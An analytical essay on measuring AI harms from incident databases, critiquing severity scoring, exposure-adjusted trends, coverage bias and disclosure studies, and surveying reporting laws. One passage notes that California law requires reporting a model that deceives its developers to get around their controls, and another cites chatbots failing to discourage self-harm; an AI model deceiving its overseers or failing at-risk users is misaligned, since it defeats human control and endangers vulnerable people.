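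This result is encouraging but probably too favourable to the models. MIT revised the instructions and tested them on the same ten incidents, so the revisions may suit those incidents better than others. The comparison with the reviewers was also uneven, because MIT measured the models against the reviewers' joint answer but measured the reviewers only against each other. Each reviewer had helped to write the joint answer and probably agreed with it more than with the other reviewer's first answer. A model could therefore beat the human score and still be less accurate than either reviewer.

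A model that agrees with humans can still be inconsistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three best models on severity, but across all the tasks it gave the same answer on repeated runs only 69% of the time, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6. MIT planned a larger study and intended to set aside some incidents for testing.

### Why averages can mislead

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, object to averaging numerical severity ratings because the ratings give only an order. A 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 is not necessarily as large as the step from 1 to 2.

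Suppose two incidents of one kind of harm are rated 1 and 5 for severity, and two of another kind are rated 3 and 4. The second kind has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3. But if the five levels stood for 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, the first kind would average 500 deaths per incident and the second 55.

Vei and colleagues proposed a score from 0 to 1 that is meant to use only the order of the levels. Its formula simplifies to the average rank minus a half, divided by the number of levels, so it is still an average and treats every step between levels as equal.

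They applied the score to a ranking of who was harmed, with artists at the bottom, workers in the middle and the general public at the top. On this scale, the death of a worker is less severe than a nuisance to the public. They present the order as an illustration that users can change, but it largely determines the results. Political and economic harm ranked first with a score of 0.85, but could have scored anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 under other orders. Small changes to the order hardly affected the ranking of harms, but this supports the results only if the original order was roughly right.

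Giudici and colleagues applied the same score to MIT's ratings of 1,498 incidents, taken from the tracker in June 2026. MIT had rated each category of harm three times, for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Malicious content had the highest score for direct harm, at 0.359, which corresponds to an average rating of about 1.7. Environmental damage had the lowest score, which corresponds to an average rating of 1.0.

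They then combined the three ratings using Lorenz zonoids. A Lorenz curve shows how unevenly something such as income is distributed, and a zonoid extends the idea to several quantities at once. For each kind of harm, the researchers counted the incidents at each of the five levels and measured how unevenly they were spread. This avoids any assumption about the distance between levels, but only because it also ignores their order, so a kind of harm whose incidents were all catastrophic would get the same score as one whose incidents were all negligible.

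As a result, the ranking was almost reversed. Environmental damage came first, at 0.461, and malicious content last. A category whose incidents all had the same rating would score 0.462, so environmental damage came first because nearly all its ratings were "negligible". An earlier summary by the MIT AI Risk Initiative mentions only one incident with a higher rating for direct environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score does not by itself indicate greater severity, but they also suggest that high-scoring categories may deserve more attention, although their figures do not support this.

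Counting the incidents at or above a given level within one category is safer, because the count depends only on the order of the levels. In the June data, 10 of the 1,498 incidents had the highest rating for direct financial harm. Another 1,166 had a rating of 1, but most of these probably involved no financial loss.

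## What can be inferred from the counts

The number of incidents in a database (R) depends on how much people use AI (exposure, E), how often harm occurs per unit of exposure (h), and what share of the harms the database records (coverage, c), so that R = E × h × c. The true number of incidents is E × h.

Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents of some kind every year. If a database records 2% of them one year and 3% the next, its count rises by 50%, from 20 to 30, although the amount of harm has not changed. If coverage had stayed the same, the count would have risen just as much if people had used AI 50% more, or if each use had become 50% more likely to cause an incident. These explanations call for different responses, and we can't tell from the count alone which is correct.

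### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods, usually consecutive years. The analyst starts with a precise "monitoring question", which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events count and over what period. The best evidence is official data, such as crash reports. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

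The two trends together give one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

Total harm can still rise when a trajectory is "mitigating", because exposure may grow faster than the technology improves. To allow for uncertainty, a program repeatedly draws random values within the analyst's margins of error and calculates how often each trajectory occurs. When the direction of a trend is uncertain, "unclassifiable" gets more weight.

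Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify three of the five cases they examined: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests based on face recognition, and deepfake investment scams. For the scams, they had FBI figures on complaints, but nobody knows how many people scammers approached. Attackers don't disclose their attempts, and few people report the ones that fail.

### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

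Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how often the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them. Nobody publishes this number, so they estimated it, mostly from OpenAI's data. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all US chatbot users gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

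From OpenAI's tests, the paper infers that the default model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These rates give 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm per exposure therefore fell from 60% (2.4 million of 4 million) to 33% (4 million of 12 million), or to about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer is nearly right.) The weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

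The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure rate, so the improvement comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures about its own models. Mengesha and colleagues assume that other companies' chatbots failed as often as OpenAI's. They also apply results from "challenging" test conversations to all relevant conversations, which probably overstates the number of failures.

The total for 2025 was well above that for 2024, but the annual totals also don't show that weekly failures rose and then fell. The paper estimates that weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Despite this growth, the same assumptions give slightly fewer failures a week at the end (about 29,000) than at the start (about 31,000). Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

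The incident databases gave very different answers to the same question:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIID assessed number of harms | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000–55,000 times |
| AIM matching entries | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| AIM individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated failed conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

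The very wide range for AIID comes from composite narratives. A language model estimated how many harms each entry described, and two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase. One described chatbot personas on several platforms that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The other was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. But those users are people a chatbot might harm, so they belong in the estimate of exposure. The main estimate probably relies on the same statement, in which case AIID does not independently support that estimate.

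Three more of AIID's 12 entries described safety tests rather than conversations with people at risk. Under the paper's procedure, an analyst should not report a trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either year. AIID had only two in 2024, and AIM had one individual case left after cleaning. Individual cases tripled in both databases, but a rise from one to three could easily be due to chance.

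### When coverage changes

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than single estimates because stable biases cancel out. If a database records 2% of incidents in both years, its count grows at the same rate as the true number. The argument fails if coverage changes, as it probably does. AIID depends heavily on one editor's time, and AIM changed its method in November 2024, near the end of the first year in the self-harm comparison. A widely reported lawsuit can also prompt journalists to look for similar cases and families to suspect a chatbot.

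*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by an AI insurance company, compares the growth of incidents with the growth of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Its incident index averages generative AI incidents from AIID, lawsuits, and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. This index rose 3.8-fold while the report's index of use rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

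The fall was even steeper in the comparison of AIID incidents alone with business spending on access to AI models. Incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold, so the ratio fell to 8.7% of its 2023 level. A loss of coverage could explain this entirely only if AIID's coverage in 2025 were less than a tenth of what it was in 2023. But business spending is a poor measure of exposure when many of the recorded harms involve consumers.

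Trout and colleagues point out that greater public interest in AI leads to more reports, while individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. They suspect the second effect is much stronger, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. They also removed one or two data series at a time and found that the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. This makes it unlikely that a single source produced the result, but the check can't detect a change in coverage that affects most sources at once.

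In one comparison, Trout and colleagues use data from a single company, OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues think OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations, which would hide an improvement in safety. Coverage can therefore distort a trend in either direction.

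### Recorded incidents as a minimum

A database that can't show a trend might still show a minimum for how much harm has occurred. Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases this way, and think the minimum usually holds even if a database counts some incidents twice, because so many others are missing. That is plausible for common harms. For example, AIM's 77 entries are far fewer than the estimated 4 million failed conversations, so the duplicates don't invalidate the minimum.

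Counting errors can matter a great deal for rare harms. After cleaning, AIM's 77 entries contained only four victims of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm, so an analyst who reported at least 77 victims would have no evidence for 73 of them. For wrongful arrests, the language model estimated that 15 to 71 people were harmed in AIID's 2024 entries, while the American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases that year. The ACLU's list is probably incomplete, but the two supposed minimums differ by a factor of at least seven.

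The counts also include unproven allegations, and a court may later find that a chatbot did not contribute to a death. To get a real minimum, an analyst has to remove duplicates, tests and composite narratives, then count only the cases with good evidence that the harm happened and that AI helped to cause it. Entries without that evidence may still be worth studying, but counting them measures public allegations.

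### Estimating what is missing

Researchers in other fields estimate the number of missing cases from the overlap between lists. For example, *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates how many fatal incidents and deaths no reporting system recorded, using data on which systems recorded each known incident.

Suppose two AI incident databases each contain 210 incidents, of which 80 are in both. The second database contains 80 of the first's 210 incidents, or 38%. If it also contains 38% of all incidents, the total is 210/0.38, or about 550.

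This works only if being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. AIID and AIM both rely heavily on the news, so they tend to find the same incidents and miss the same ones. The numbers above could also arise from 1,000 real incidents, if each database found 40% of 500 newsworthy incidents and 2% of 500 obscure ones. The estimate of 550 would then be little more than half the true number.

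Mistakes in matching have the opposite effect. If the researcher recognised only 40 of the 80 shared incidents, the estimate would double to about 1,100. No one seems to have published an overlap estimate for AI incidents. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates when they built their registry of AI agent incidents, but they warn that duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found.

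### Comparing incidents with company disclosures

Some questions depend less on coverage, such as whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whose Risks Count?* by combining incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM and comparing them with the risk warnings that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

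They removed AIM entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, then merged duplicates and treated later lawsuits and fines as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 were only in AIM. They dated each incident from the start of the harm where they could. Where they knew both dates, the database's date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, which is enough to move many incidents into the following year.

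For 1,901 incidents, the company had made suitable filings both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either time. This share was 33% for system failures, such as errors and security flaws, and 98% for "social system harms", such as disinformation and concentration of power. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the databases rely on the media and are biased towards large companies in the English-speaking world, but they do not correct for this. They also count harms alleged in lawsuits as reported. The contrast between 33% and 98% should be fairly robust if the recorded incidents are typical of their type, because it does not depend on how many of each type the databases hold. The 13 companies with incidents of both types showed a similar gap in earlier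 disclosure.

The overall figure of one half is less reliable. Of the system failures and social system harms combined, 44% went undisclosed. If the two types were in fact equally common, and the databases had missed more of the social system harms, the figure would be about 65%. The sample also leaves out companies that don't file with the Commission, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

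### Uses that do not require a rate

Aviation incident reports have the same limits. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation safety and merges reports of the same event. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's warning that the reports can't show how often incidents happen overall or provide a stable trend. AI incident databases have the added problem that exposure is much harder to measure than in aviation.

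Voluntary reports can still show that a kind of failure happens. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. They compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, and found that every test involved an attack. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would therefore never test for accidents such as an agent deleting a database by mistake. This would be a gap in the tests even if such accidents were rare.

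A regulator can similarly use the databases to find cases to investigate or to choose questions for a survey. Researchers can also study what happened after an incident, as Richards, Benn and Zilka did with companies' responses. These uses need well-documented cases, but not a representative sample.

### What mandatory reporting would add

Official data can be much better, as they are for driverless cars. US companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety regulator, which recorded 537 that fitted Mengesha and colleagues' question in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91%.

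The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because it depends on the share driven by Waymo, the largest operator. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. The rate for 2025 would be about 4.4 using only the 49% estimate and about 7.5 using only the 68% estimate, both below the rate for 2024.

Few AI harms have comparable data, and the new laws on AI would fill only part of the gap. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires companies to report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. It does not require them to report near misses. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for the rest.

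California's law covers far fewer events. Developers of the most advanced models must report harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to it. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no harm occurs, when this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition of a reportable event.

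These laws could reveal incidents that no journalist would have found, along with technical details that only the company has. A fixed legal threshold should also make coverage depend less on the news, though reports may rise at first simply because companies are learning what to submit. But few of the estimated 4 million failed conversations about self-harm would qualify under any of the three laws.

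Trout and colleagues want the US to go further by requiring disclosure of severe incidents and creating a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on NASA's. The voluntary database could help explain why systems fail, but NASA's warning about frequencies would apply to it too. To calculate a rate from the mandatory reports, regulators would also need figures on how much the systems are used, like those they have for miles driven.
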